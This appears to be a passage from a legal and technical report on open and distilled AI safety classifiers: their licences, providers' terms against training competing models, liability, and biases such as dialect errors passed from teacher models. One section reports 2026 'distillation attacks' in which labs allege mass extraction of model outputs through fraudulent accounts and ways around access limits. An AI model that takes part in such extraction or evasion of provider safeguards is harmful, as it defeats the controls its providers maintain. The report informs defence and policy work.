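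A classifier's training data can have a stricter licence than its base model. BeaverTails, a large public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, uses CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use. ToxicChat has the same licence. The open classifier GuardReasoner was trained on both datasets and built on Llama models, whose licence allows commercial use.

Lawyers disagree about whether a dataset's non-commercial condition carries over to a model trained on it. The Creative Commons licence applies only to uses that need permission under copyright or a similar right. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining without permission, unless the owner has reserved those rights, and a trained classifier might not contain any protected part of the dataset. A company that only downloads the classifier has never accepted the dataset's licence. But the non-commercial condition applies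 directly to a company that downloads BeaverTails to fine-tune its own commercial product, and that company would do better to use other data.

Some dataset owners impose limits by contract, which can bind a company even where copyright doesn't. One NVIDIA agreement lets a company train its AI products internally on the datasets it receives but prohibits passing the datasets on.

Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights. US law protects only works with a human author, and a training algorithm sets the weights. A lab could argue that its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training method, though those choices may be too remote from the individual weights to count as authorship. The EU also protects databases that required substantial investment, but it's uncertain whether a set of weights is a database. Dolan argues that licences written for software might not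 explicitly cover all of these rights, which is one reason the Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW.

If weights have no such protection, a licence would mainly bind people who agreed to it as a contract. Meta would have a stronger claim against a developer who clicked "I Accept" than against someone who received a copy from a stranger. A small company gains little from this uncertainty, because going to court could cost more than choosing a classifier with simpler terms.

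Another dispute is whether a model's weights can contain infringing copies of other people's works. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful reproductions of memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Both were first-instance rulings. A classifier that outputs one word is unlikely to reproduce a song, but under the Munich court's reasoning, a copy inside its weights can still infringe copyright.

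### Three candidates for a German company

Suppose a 20-person company in Leipzig sells moderation software to forum operators. It wants to fine-tune a classifier on German posts and ship the weights inside its paid product.

Llama Guard 4 is the wrong choice because the company's principal place of business is in the EU, so on the most likely reading Meta grants it no right to copy or modify the model. The permission for end users doesn't help a company that wants to fine-tune the weights and distribute them. The company could instead use Llama Guard 3 8B, since Meta describes that model as text-only. Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* would then require it to display "Built with Llama", include the licence and start the fine-tuned model's name with "Llama". NVIDIA's classifier based on Llama 3.1, for example, is named llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3.

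The company can lawfully use Nemotron 3.5, but with more paperwork. It can charge for the product and keep its modifications private. It must supply the OpenMDW licence and the Gemma terms, mark the files it changed, add Google's notice and write the Gemma use restrictions into its customer contracts. A forum operator that passes the software on must also pass on those restrictions. A company with a standard contract could do this in an afternoon, but it would have to explain to customers why a moderation tool comes with Google's terms.

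NVIDIA lists German among the guard's supported languages, but it used Google Translate to translate all the human-written prompts in the training data from English. The training data may therefore lack the slang and spellings that German users write, which makes the company's own fine-tuning data more important.

Shieldstral has the simplest terms of the three. The company has to include the Apache licence, keep any notices and mark its changes. It doesn't need to impose a use policy on customers or put Mistral's name on the product. It would still have to check Shieldstral's accuracy in German and the terms of any outside data it uses for fine-tuning. Shieldstral is the better choice if it performs about as well as Nemotron on German posts, but Nemotron is worth the extra contract work if it catches far more abuse.

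Whichever model the company chooses, it should save the version of the licence that came with the weights. The posts it uses for fine-tuning probably contain personal data, so EU data-protection law applies to them whatever the model's licence allows.

### What "as is" means for the company

All of these licences provide the model "as is", meaning the lab doesn't promise that the classifier works. Meta's licence also makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the model is appropriate to use. If Llama Guard misses a threat or flags an innocent customer, the developer can't claim a refund or damages from Meta unless the law overrides the licence.

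Meta's licence and NVIDIA's 2025 and 2026 agreements also require the user to indemnify the lab, which means covering its costs if a third party makes a claim over the user's use of the model. If a forum using Meta's classifier bans someone because of a false flag, and that person sues both the forum and Meta, Meta could ask the forum to pay its costs. Apache 2.0 requires indemnity only from developers who offer their own warranty or accept extra liability, and the Gemma terms and OpenMDW do not require it.

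The company in Leipzig can't simply pass the disclaimer on to its own customers. German law limits how far a seller can exclude liability in standard contract terms, particularly for gross negligence and injury. The EU's new product liability directive also covers software, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that builds a free classifier into a commercial product can be liable if a defect in the classifier injures someone, even if it wasn't careless.

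### Laws that a borrowed classifier only partly satisfies

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users can see each other's content, if the service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. It has no general exemption for small companies, although the expected measures depend on a service's size and risk. Its duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025. A covered forum has to assess the risk of illegal content, keep a written record, remove such content quickly once it knows about it, and let users report content and complain about decisions. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

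A borrowed classifier can help the forum find content to review, but it can't write the risk assessment or run the complaints process. Its categories also don't match UK criminal law. Meta's label for hate, for example, covers content that demeans people because of characteristics such as religion or disability, and much of that is lawful in the UK. Some services also need a tool that compares uploads with hashes of known child abuse images, which Llama Guard doesn't do. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends this for file-sharing services of any size that are at high risk of hosting such images.

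California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and also has no exemption for small operators. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that only handle customer service. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, publish it on their website, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

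A safety classifier used for this task may not define self-harm as the law does. Meta defines the Llama Guard 4 category as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" acts of self-harm. A user who writes "I don't want to be alive any more" isn't encouraging anyone, so a classifier that applied the definition correctly could leave the message unflagged, even though the law requires a referral. An operator would do better to write a separate rule for expressions of distress, apply it with Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, and test it on realistic messages.

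The operator would also have to connect the classifier's verdict to an actual referral and count the referrals. From July 2027, operators have to report the number of referrals each year, and they are expected under the law to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. A content classifier does not help with the law's separate requirements to tell users they are talking to an AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind known minors at least every three hours.

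The Digital Services Act adds duties for the Leipzig company's customers in the EU when their forums remove a post. Small companies are exempt from many of the Act's rules for online platforms, but even a very small forum has to accept reports of illegal content and give the author of a removed post a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the post broke, whether the forum used automation, and how the author can challenge the removal, so a verdict of "unsafe, S10" is not enough. gpt-oss-safeguard can draft a fuller explanation, but its reasoning sometimes includes invented content, so a moderator should check the draft against the post and the forum's rules before sending it.

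## Terms of service on labels from closed models

The provider's terms of service, which a developer accepts when opening an account, govern training labels made with a closed model. There is no model licence because the developer never receives the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build competing models with their services, but only OpenAI's contract has a written exception for classifiers.

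### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

The OpenAI Services Agreement prohibits customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. One exception covers models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as classifiers. The customer must not distribute these models or make them commercially available to third parties.

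The exception is very probably still in force. Its wording is the same in the public edition of OpenAI's agreement from May 2025 and in the edition that the US government's procurement agency approved in April 2026. The current public edition took effect between the two, on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas had found no substantive change as of its last capture in October 2026. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already included the exception. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the agreement if the two conflict, contain no rule on training models with output.

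OpenAI can update the agreement and treats continued use as acceptance. Before labelling anything, a developer should check the definition of "Permitted Exception" in the current agreement and save a dated copy.

The exception lifts only the ban on competing models. A separate clause forbids reverse engineering, which includes "model extraction or stealing attacks". The agreement doesn't define these attacks, but the clause is about discovering the source code or underlying components of OpenAI's systems. A forum that has an OpenAI model apply the forum's own policy to posts isn't trying to discover either. A developer who sends the Moderation API hundreds of thousands of texts to reproduce its scores is closer to violating the clause, because they are trying to copy one of OpenAI's classifiers.

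The agreement covers OpenAI's services for businesses and developers, so someone who labels posts through a personal ChatGPT account can't rely on the exception.

### Anthropic's contract and its help page

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to access its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing AI models. Customers also may not duplicate the services or support anyone else's attempt to do either. The terms have no exception for classifiers, but the ban on competing products covers only classifiers that compete with Anthropic.

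Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more specific but less consistent. It first prohibits customers from training or developing AI models without written permission, then allows them to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, including specialised classifiers, and gives content categorisation as an example. But its list of prohibited uses includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, this bans building those classifiers by distillation, the usual method, because distillation uses the teacher model's labels as training targets.

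The prohibited list most plausibly gives examples of competing models, because it follows a sentence about models that compete with Anthropic's. If so, a forum is allowed to train a filter on Claude's verdicts. It is unclear whether the page itself counts as the written permission or whether each customer has to ask for it.

The help page's legal weight is also uncertain. The commercial terms name several documents that form part of the contract, but the help page isn't one of them. Any change to the contract needs both parties' signatures, apart from updates that Anthropic posts to the terms. So Anthropic would have trouble enforcing a ban that appears only on the page, and a customer can't fully rely on a permission that appears only there. A court might still be reluctant to penalise a customer for doing what the page allows. Courts often read unclear wording against the company that wrote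 it, but Anthropic tries to rule this out in its terms by treating neither party as the drafter.

A developer who wants more than an internal filter should describe the classifier to Anthropic and get a written answer. The developer should also use an API key rather than a personal Claude subscription. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) generally prohibit automated access without a key, and their ban on competing products extends to training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could cover even classifiers that don't compete with Anthropic's products.

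### Google's Gemini terms

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services, such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, to develop models that compete with those services. They also forbid attempts to extract or replicate any component of the services. This wording dates from April 2025, and a summary that ConductAtlas stored in May 2026 still listed both bans.

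The clause has no exception for classifiers, but its examples, the Gemini API and AI Studio, favour the developer. Both give access to general-purpose models, and few customers would consider a filter that outputs one label a substitute. The ban on replication is a greater concern for a developer who tries to match Gemini's labels as closely as possible.

Two other Google rules affect a forum that labels its users' posts. Google may use content sent to its unpaid services to improve its products, so the forum should use the paid service. The terms also forbid using the API as part of a website that under-18s are likely to visit, so a forum for teenagers couldn't have Gemini check posts live. It could argue that labelling old posts offline and then running its own classifier doesn't make Gemini part of the site, but it should ask Google first.

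### What counts as competing

None of the three providers defines "compete". In the narrow sense, two products compete if a customer would choose between them. In a much wider sense, a model competes with the provider's model if it does a job that the provider's model could have done. Frontier models can do almost any text task, so the wide sense would cover nearly every model a customer might train.

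OpenAI's exception suggests that its lawyers thought at least some classifiers compete with its products, since the exception would otherwise serve no purpose. OpenAI also offers moderation tools, including the Moderation API and gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform could choose between those and a startup's filter, so the startup competes with OpenAI even in the narrow sense. Both OpenAI tools are free, which would make lost sales hard to prove but doesn't settle whether the startup competes.

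Anthropic offers developers no separate safety classifier, but its documentation includes a guide to moderating content with Claude. It could therefore argue that a company selling a moderation filter takes business from Claude. However, the help page lets customers train models to analyse sentiment and summarise documents, which Claude can also do. This suggests that Anthropic uses the narrow sense of competing.

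### Four cases

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal filter | Allowed by the exception | Probably allowed, despite conflicting wording | Probably allowed |
| Filter in a product for sale | Probably a breach | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open release of the weights | Probably a breach | Unclear | Unclear |
| Download of someone else's classifier | Not bound by the maker's contract | Not bound by the maker's contract | Not bound by the maker's contract |

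**An internal filter.** Suppose the sexual-health forum has an OpenAI model label 20,000 old posts under the forum's policy, trains a small classifier on the labels and runs it on its own server. OpenAI's exception covers this use, even if the filter replaces calls the forum would otherwise have paid OpenAI for. The exception would no longer apply if the forum gave the classifier's weights to another forum, even for free.

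**A filter inside a product.** The company in Leipzig sells moderation software, so its customers would be buying the classifier's verdicts. It would lose the exception if it shipped the weights, which counts as distribution, or if it kept them on its server and sold access, which makes the classifier commercially available to third parties. Losing the exception isn't automatically a breach, because OpenAI bans only models that compete, but that defence is weak for moderation software. A company that sells a tutoring chatbot and uses a classifier only to guard it has a better argument, because its customers are buying a tutor, though it would still be relying on an untested reading.

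The Leipzig company can avoid the problem by using an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. That model slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, so giving up a closed teacher may reduce quality only a little for this task, though the loss is probably larger relative to newer closed models.

WildGuard was trained partly on GPT-4's labels, and its weights are public. Under OpenAI's current wording, a developer who did the same would fall outside the exception, because publishing weights is distribution even if nobody pays for them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have acted against WildGuard, but that could reflect permission, tolerance or a lack of interest, so it isn't a reliable precedent for other developers.

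Publishing only the labelled dataset is easier to defend under OpenAI's agreement than under Anthropic's. OpenAI's agreement restricts developing models and gives the customer ownership of the output. Anthropic's terms prohibit a customer from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model, and a public dataset could support such an attempt without the customer's knowledge.

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. A developer who downloads WildGuard has not agreed to OpenAI's terms on the GPT-4 labels used to train it, so any claim OpenAI had would be against WildGuard's makers.

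Many downloaders have OpenAI accounts of their own, but OpenAI's ban on competing models doesn't cover labels that OpenAI generated for someone else. The agreement defines "Output" as output based on the input of the customer and its users, and responses generated for other users aren't the customer's output. Anthropic's and Google's bans apply to people who use or access their services, which someone who only downloads a classifier hasn't done.

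This protection has limits. A company that pays a contractor to break OpenAI's terms and then takes the finished classifier could be liable for inducing the breach. A provider might also persuade a hosting site to remove a classifier, which would leave existing users without updates. Before building on a classifier, a developer should find out which models labelled its training data. Documentation is sometimes wrong about this, as GLiGuard's is.

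### Contract claims without copyright

OpenAI would struggle to claim the labels as its property, because its agreement assigns all its rights in output to the customer. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with the terms, so a customer in breach might not own its labels. There is probably little to own, because a verdict of "unsafe" is too short for copyright and even a long written rationale lacks the human author that US law requires. Irish law, which governs both companies' contracts with EU customers, does recognise copyright in some computer-generated works. It gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements for creating the work, who could be the customer.

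Any claim would therefore rest mainly on the contract. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce such clauses. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. They argue that if a model's outputs have no copyright, a provider shouldn't be able to get the same protection through a contract. They consider bans on competition weaker than bans on harmful use, and note that providers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction.

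Some rulings limit a company's power to control copying through its terms of service when it doesn't own the copyright. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that federal law displaced its attempt to control copying through its terms. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts, partly because X was seeking copyright-like control over content that belonged to its users.

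Other rulings favour the labs. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings, although copyright didn't protect the listings. *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005) is closer to the labs' situation. Altera's software turned a customer's chip design into a file, and its licence let customers use that file only to program Altera's chips. Clear Logic, a rival, had customers send it the files and used them to make competing chips. The appeals court that covers California upheld a verdict against Clear Logic for inducing customers to break the licence, and held that copyright law didn't override the claim.

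OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts with US customers use California law, so *Altera* is a serious obstacle to Henderson and Lemley's argument. The case shows that a company can restrict by contract what customers do with a tool's output, and that a rival who never signed the contract can be liable for encouraging a breach. It doesn't suggest that someone who merely downloads a finished classifier would be liable.

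California also voids contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business, but its supreme court held in 2020 that a restraint between businesses is void only if unreasonable. A customer bound by OpenAI's clause can still build the same classifier with labels from people or an open model, so a court could well find the clause reasonable.

The argument from federal copyright law doesn't help the company in Leipzig. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case brought by Ryanair that the owner of a database may limit its use by contract even if no copyright or database right protects it. Irish courts follow that ruling. The Leipzig company would have to rely on the meaning of "compete" or on competition law, and both arguments are uncertain and expensive to make.

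### What a provider could do about a breach

The most immediate risk is losing the account, since OpenAI and Anthropic can both suspend customers that break these rules. Suspension would have little effect on a forum that used the model only for labelling, but it could take a startup offline within a day if its whole product runs on the same account.

A small customer probably faces only small financial claims. OpenAI can claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if a customer breaks its restrictions on use, but the agreement generally caps each party's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A developer who spent $500 on labels would normally owe at most $500. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a developer who read the restrictions and ignored them acted wilfully. Anthropic's terms have a similar cap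 and exclude lost profits.

Most disputes go to private arbitration, which is one reason courts may take years to settle what these clauses mean. Both companies can still ask for an order to stop the conduct. For a company selling a classifier, an order to stop distribution could cost far more than the damages. It is unclear whether a court would also order the company to delete the weights, since the customer owns the labels under OpenAI's agreement.

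### The distillation disputes of 2026

The labs' recent complaints concern much larger operations. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At about the same time, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around OpenAI's access limits, according to Huxiu's report on the US response, *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

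Alibaba also makes Qwen3Guard, but its labels came from Qwen models, so the accusation is no reason in itself to stop using it.

Anthropic has responded mainly with technical barriers and lobbying. In July, it urged the US government to tighten export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By October, it had separated older models from newer ones and restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, since such edits can be used to draw out the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). No court appears to have ruled in these disputes on whether the clauses are enforceable.

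These defences could affect an honest developer. In Anthropic's February figures, fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A developer who used one account to label 97,000 prompts, the number Cruz Filho and colleagues labelled with Llama Guard 3, would make about 145 times as many exchanges. Providers therefore can't tell a small classifier project from an attack by volume alone, and have to look at other signs, such as false identities, coordinated accounts and what the prompts ask for.

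Asking a closed model for verdicts with pages of reasoning looks much more like the extraction that Anthropic is trying to stop than asking for one-word verdicts, which reveal little of the model's ability. A developer who wants to train a reasoning guard on a closed model's rationales should therefore expect closer scrutiny. Anthropic's terms require customers to answer reasonable questions about their identity and use. A short record of the project's purpose, policy and labelling prompts would make those questions easy to answer.

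Congress has concentrated on foreign companies. The House passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions to raise the cost of unauthorised distillation by foreign organisations, according to Huxiu. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. A bipartisan bill from October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidance on countering foreign distillation attacks. One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that such attacks reward stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Either bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

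Huxiu describes a White House memorandum that calls foreign adversarial distillation a threat to national security. But as of October, Zhou found no comprehensive executive policy on distillation, and the US government had not responded to these allegations by putting any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Zhou does report limits on government purchases of Chinese models, so a developer who sells to US agencies should check whether those limits cover a product that contains Qwen3Guard.

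For a small developer in the US or Europe, the contract still matters more than any of these measures. The bills target foreign extraction, which is very different from a forum labelling its own posts under its own name. Such a forum could still face legal trouble if the law defined unauthorised distillation to include every breach of a provider's terms and treated it as theft. According to Huxiu, the main difficulty for lawmakers is distinguishing lawful development from unauthorised extraction.

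### The argument for a safety exception

No provider, court or bill appears to treat safety classifiers as a separate category. OpenAI's exception applies equally to a filter that detects threats and a tool that sorts invoices, and Anthropic's list of permitted models is just as general. A developer who publishes a free classifier that detects suicidal messages gets no more protection than one who sells a classifier for advertising.

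The labs give two main reasons for restricting training on their models' outputs, safety and free riding. Anthropic's help page warns that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have its safety measures, and that Anthropic can't monitor how people use those models. Anthropic adds that capabilities without safeguards could reach foreign military, intelligence and surveillance systems. The concern about free riding is that a competitor could use a lab's investment to build a rival product at a fraction of the cost.

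The first reason is persuasive for chat models but much less so for classifiers. A classifier that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" can't explain how to make a weapon, and developers use it to add a safeguard to a system that may have none. The labs want customers to have such tools. For example, an addendum to OpenAI's government agreement requires API customers to moderate content with OpenAI's own tool or an alternative.

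A government could still use a classifier to find and silence critics, and publishing a classifier's weights makes it easier to evade. The open classifiers that OpenAI, Google and Meta publish have both problems too, so these problems justify limits on particular subjects, such as nuclear weapons, more than a general ban.

Free riding is a stronger objection, but the revenue a lab loses differs greatly between cases. On the platform with a million messages a day, labelling 100,000 messages once takes about 0.03% of the calls needed to check every message for a year. A lab could see the remaining calls as lost revenue, but most small platforms could never have paid for them, so the lab loses little when they train a filter. A commercial vendor that sells one distilled filter to hundreds of platforms might take away customers who could have paid.

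*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) offers a precedent for a narrow exception. It proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. The proposal covers testing, not training, but in both cases broad terms discourage work that the companies say they value.

A comparable promise for classifiers could let customers publish a model if it outputs only labels or scores, applies a written content policy and has documentation naming the teacher model and its version. Excluding written rationales from the training data would make it harder to copy a chat model's abilities under the guise of a safety project. A provider could also require registration above a certain volume and exclude weapons topics. OpenAI's agreement already defines classifiers by their purpose, so it would need little change. OpenAI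 could drop the condition on distribution for classifiers that meet the extra requirements.

Such a promise would mostly help careful developers. A clause about distribution won't deter someone willing to open thousands of false accounts, but it may lead a nonprofit that consults a lawyer not to publish a useful classifier. Open release would also let outsiders test the classifier for errors, which they can't do if it has to stay inside one company.

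The argument is weaker for classifiers that a company sells. The buyer gets some of the same safety benefit, but the seller could pay for a licence out of its revenue, and the lab has a fair claim to a share of that revenue. Anthropic's terms already allow it to approve such uses case by case. A standard licence with a published price would suit small vendors better, since few could negotiate with a frontier lab.

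## Errors that pass from the lab to its copies, and how to find them

A developer who copies a classifier also copies many of its mistakes. A mistake can come from the teacher's labels, the list of harms, the values behind that list, the training data or the base model, and often comes from several of these at once. Public benchmarks may contain the same mistake, so a copy can score well on them and still treat some users unfairly.

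### Wrong labels copied from a teacher

A student model learns its teacher's labels, right or wrong. Cruz Filho and colleagues treated Llama Guard 3's labels as authoritative and used the source datasets' labels only to check how often the two agreed. If a prompt's original label was right and Llama Guard's was wrong, the student trained on the wrong one.

A student that copies its teacher closely has to repeat some of its mistakes. Systematic mistakes do the most damage because the student is most likely to repeat them. If the teacher mislabels most harmless posts in one dialect, for example, the student learns that pattern. Errors on a few unrelated prompts largely cancel out, because the student also trains on many similar prompts with correct labels.

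A copy can even be worse than the original. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that when a teacher model kept some bias after an attempt to remove it, the student model trained to copy it sometimes amplified that bias. The teacher and student also disagreed more often on unfamiliar data. These experiments used general classifiers, so the results may not hold for safety classifiers.

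Many wrong labels come from the people who do the labelling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on classifiers of abusive posts. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Labellers were significantly less likely to call these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A 2022 study by the same group found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A better model trained on such labels would reproduce their errors more closely.

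When a classifier disagrees with a benchmark, the benchmark's label may be wrong or may reflect a different policy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for chatbot responses, reports a check of 3,107 apparent errors against the developers' own written rules. About 67% were real errors, 19% were wrong labels in the benchmark and 18% were differences of policy. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because some cases fell into two groups. A borrower who retrained a copy to match every benchmark label would teach it new mistakes.

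### Harms missing from the taxonomy

A harm outside the taxonomy is usually labeled safe in the training data, so the classifier learns to let it through. An overall score can hide this gap. *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduced RabakBench, a benchmark of Singaporean text, and scored commercial services on each category. On the more serious kind of hate, Amazon's service scored 71.2 and Microsoft's scored 30.3. On the more serious kind of self-harm, Amazon's scored 27.2 and Microsoft's scored 58.1. Microsoft's scored 1.6 on serious misconduct. The main categories in Microsoft's service are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it probably had no rule that covered most of the misconduct.

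*Poly-Guard* found similar variation among guard models when it tested them on rules from real platforms. The models were also more robust to attack in the most severe categories than in milder ones. A platform whose main problem is a mild but common harm may therefore get less protection than the headline figures suggest.

A teacher model's taxonomy can also include a category that the model rarely assigns. Cruz Filho and colleagues considered using a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard as their teacher, but it largely failed to produce labels for self-harm and sensitive information. A student trained on its labels would have had almost no examples labeled as either.

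Some harms are hard to detect from a single message. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of grooming, where adults rely largely on praise, small talk and requests for secrecy. A message asking a child not to tell a parent about a chat could come from a stranger, or from an older sibling planning a surprise. A classifier given only the message can't distinguish the two. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless cases of this kind for grooming, coercion or scams, so a borrower can't look up how well a classifier handles them.

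### A lab's values in its categories

A copy may apply the lab's rules perfectly and still be wrong for the borrower. Qwen3Guard's political category is an obvious case, but others look like ordinary safety rules, such as whether a group may use a slur about itself. People disagree about many such cases. Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, and its multilingual versions. Native French speakers labelled as hateful 55% of the French cases that the official labels treat as harmless. A lab has to choose one answer, and every copy applies it, even to communities that might have chosen the other.

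How strict a developer chooses to be also affects how many harmless statements the classifier flags. Sabadin and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. In ten of eleven languages, it labelled 40% to 50% of them unsafe. When they also counted its "controversial" label as a flag, the figure rose to between 78% and 85%.

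A borrower can find a disagreement of this kind only by testing the copy against labels made under the borrower's own rules. Testing against the lab's labels won't reveal it, because the copy is doing what the lab intended. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, repeats a warning that the worldview of one dominant model could shape moderation norms around the world, but doesn't measure how far this has happened.

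### Common training data

Classifiers from unrelated companies can share mistakes if they learned from the same datasets, or from datasets with the same gaps. Public datasets of abuse can be very narrow. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one hate-speech dataset, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on that dataset may partly learn to recognise who wrote a tweet.

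Words for groups of people cause a related problem. If most training examples that contain "gay" or "Muslim" are abusive, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries, drawn from four datasets, to five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that the services often relied on such words. All five missed hateful statements that contained no slurs, especially those about LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. Similar training data is a likely cause of these shared errors, but the researchers couldn't confirm it because outsiders can't inspect the data.

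In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested the cause more directly. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects, and compared how filters judged the originals and the rewrites. The first row below is for NSFW-T, a small open classifier, and the second is for OpenAI's free Moderation API.

| Result | Standard English | African American | Chicano | Indian | Jamaican |
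|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged, NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Harmful prompts caught, OpenAI | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged far more prompts in two of the dialects, while OpenAI's service caught fewer harmful prompts in most of them. The problem also occurs in German, where OpenAI's service caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in the standard language and 24.1% in Bavarian. Kim, Choi and Kim also added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a text-comparison model. The typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain why it wrongly flagged more prompts in dialect.

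A classifier of the same type trained only on standard English had a false-positive rate on dialects that differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 points on average. A classifier trained on equal amounts of each variety had no gap. This is good evidence that unbalanced training data can cause the bias. But a language model produced the dialect text and no native speakers checked it, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for real users.

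### A common base model

A classifier also keeps weaknesses of the model it was fine-tuned from. *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that Aegis Guard, which NVIDIA fine-tuned from Llama Guard, behaves much like Llama Guard. The paper bases this on a few sample outputs.

LionGuard 2, a classifier that the Singapore government uses, gives stronger evidence. Tan, Chua and colleagues (*LionGuard 2*, 2025) wrote their own taxonomy and gathered local comments, but they used an OpenAI model to turn each text into a list of numbers for a small classifier. LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1 on Singlish, the local mix of English and other languages, but 66.6 on Tamil. Every model the team tried for this step was weak in Tamil, so the team's work on rules and labels couldn't remove the problem.

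Sabadin and colleagues compared two guards built from Qwen models, PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. They tested both on the harmless look-alikes described above and on hateful statements without slurs or insults.

| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
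| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are nearly equal at telling hateful cases from harmless ones, although PolyGuard flags much more of both, so they could look like quite different tools to a developer. In Hindi, both had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, while native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the two kinds of case. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter one raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages but hardly changed it in Arabic and Hindi.

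The common Qwen ancestry may contribute to the poor results in both languages, but a classifier built on an unrelated model also did poorly in them, so the two languages may be hard for current models. Both guards were built to judge requests to chatbots, so this test of hate speech is outside their intended use. This makes the differences between languages more informative than the absolute rates.

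### Hidden traits in a teacher's data

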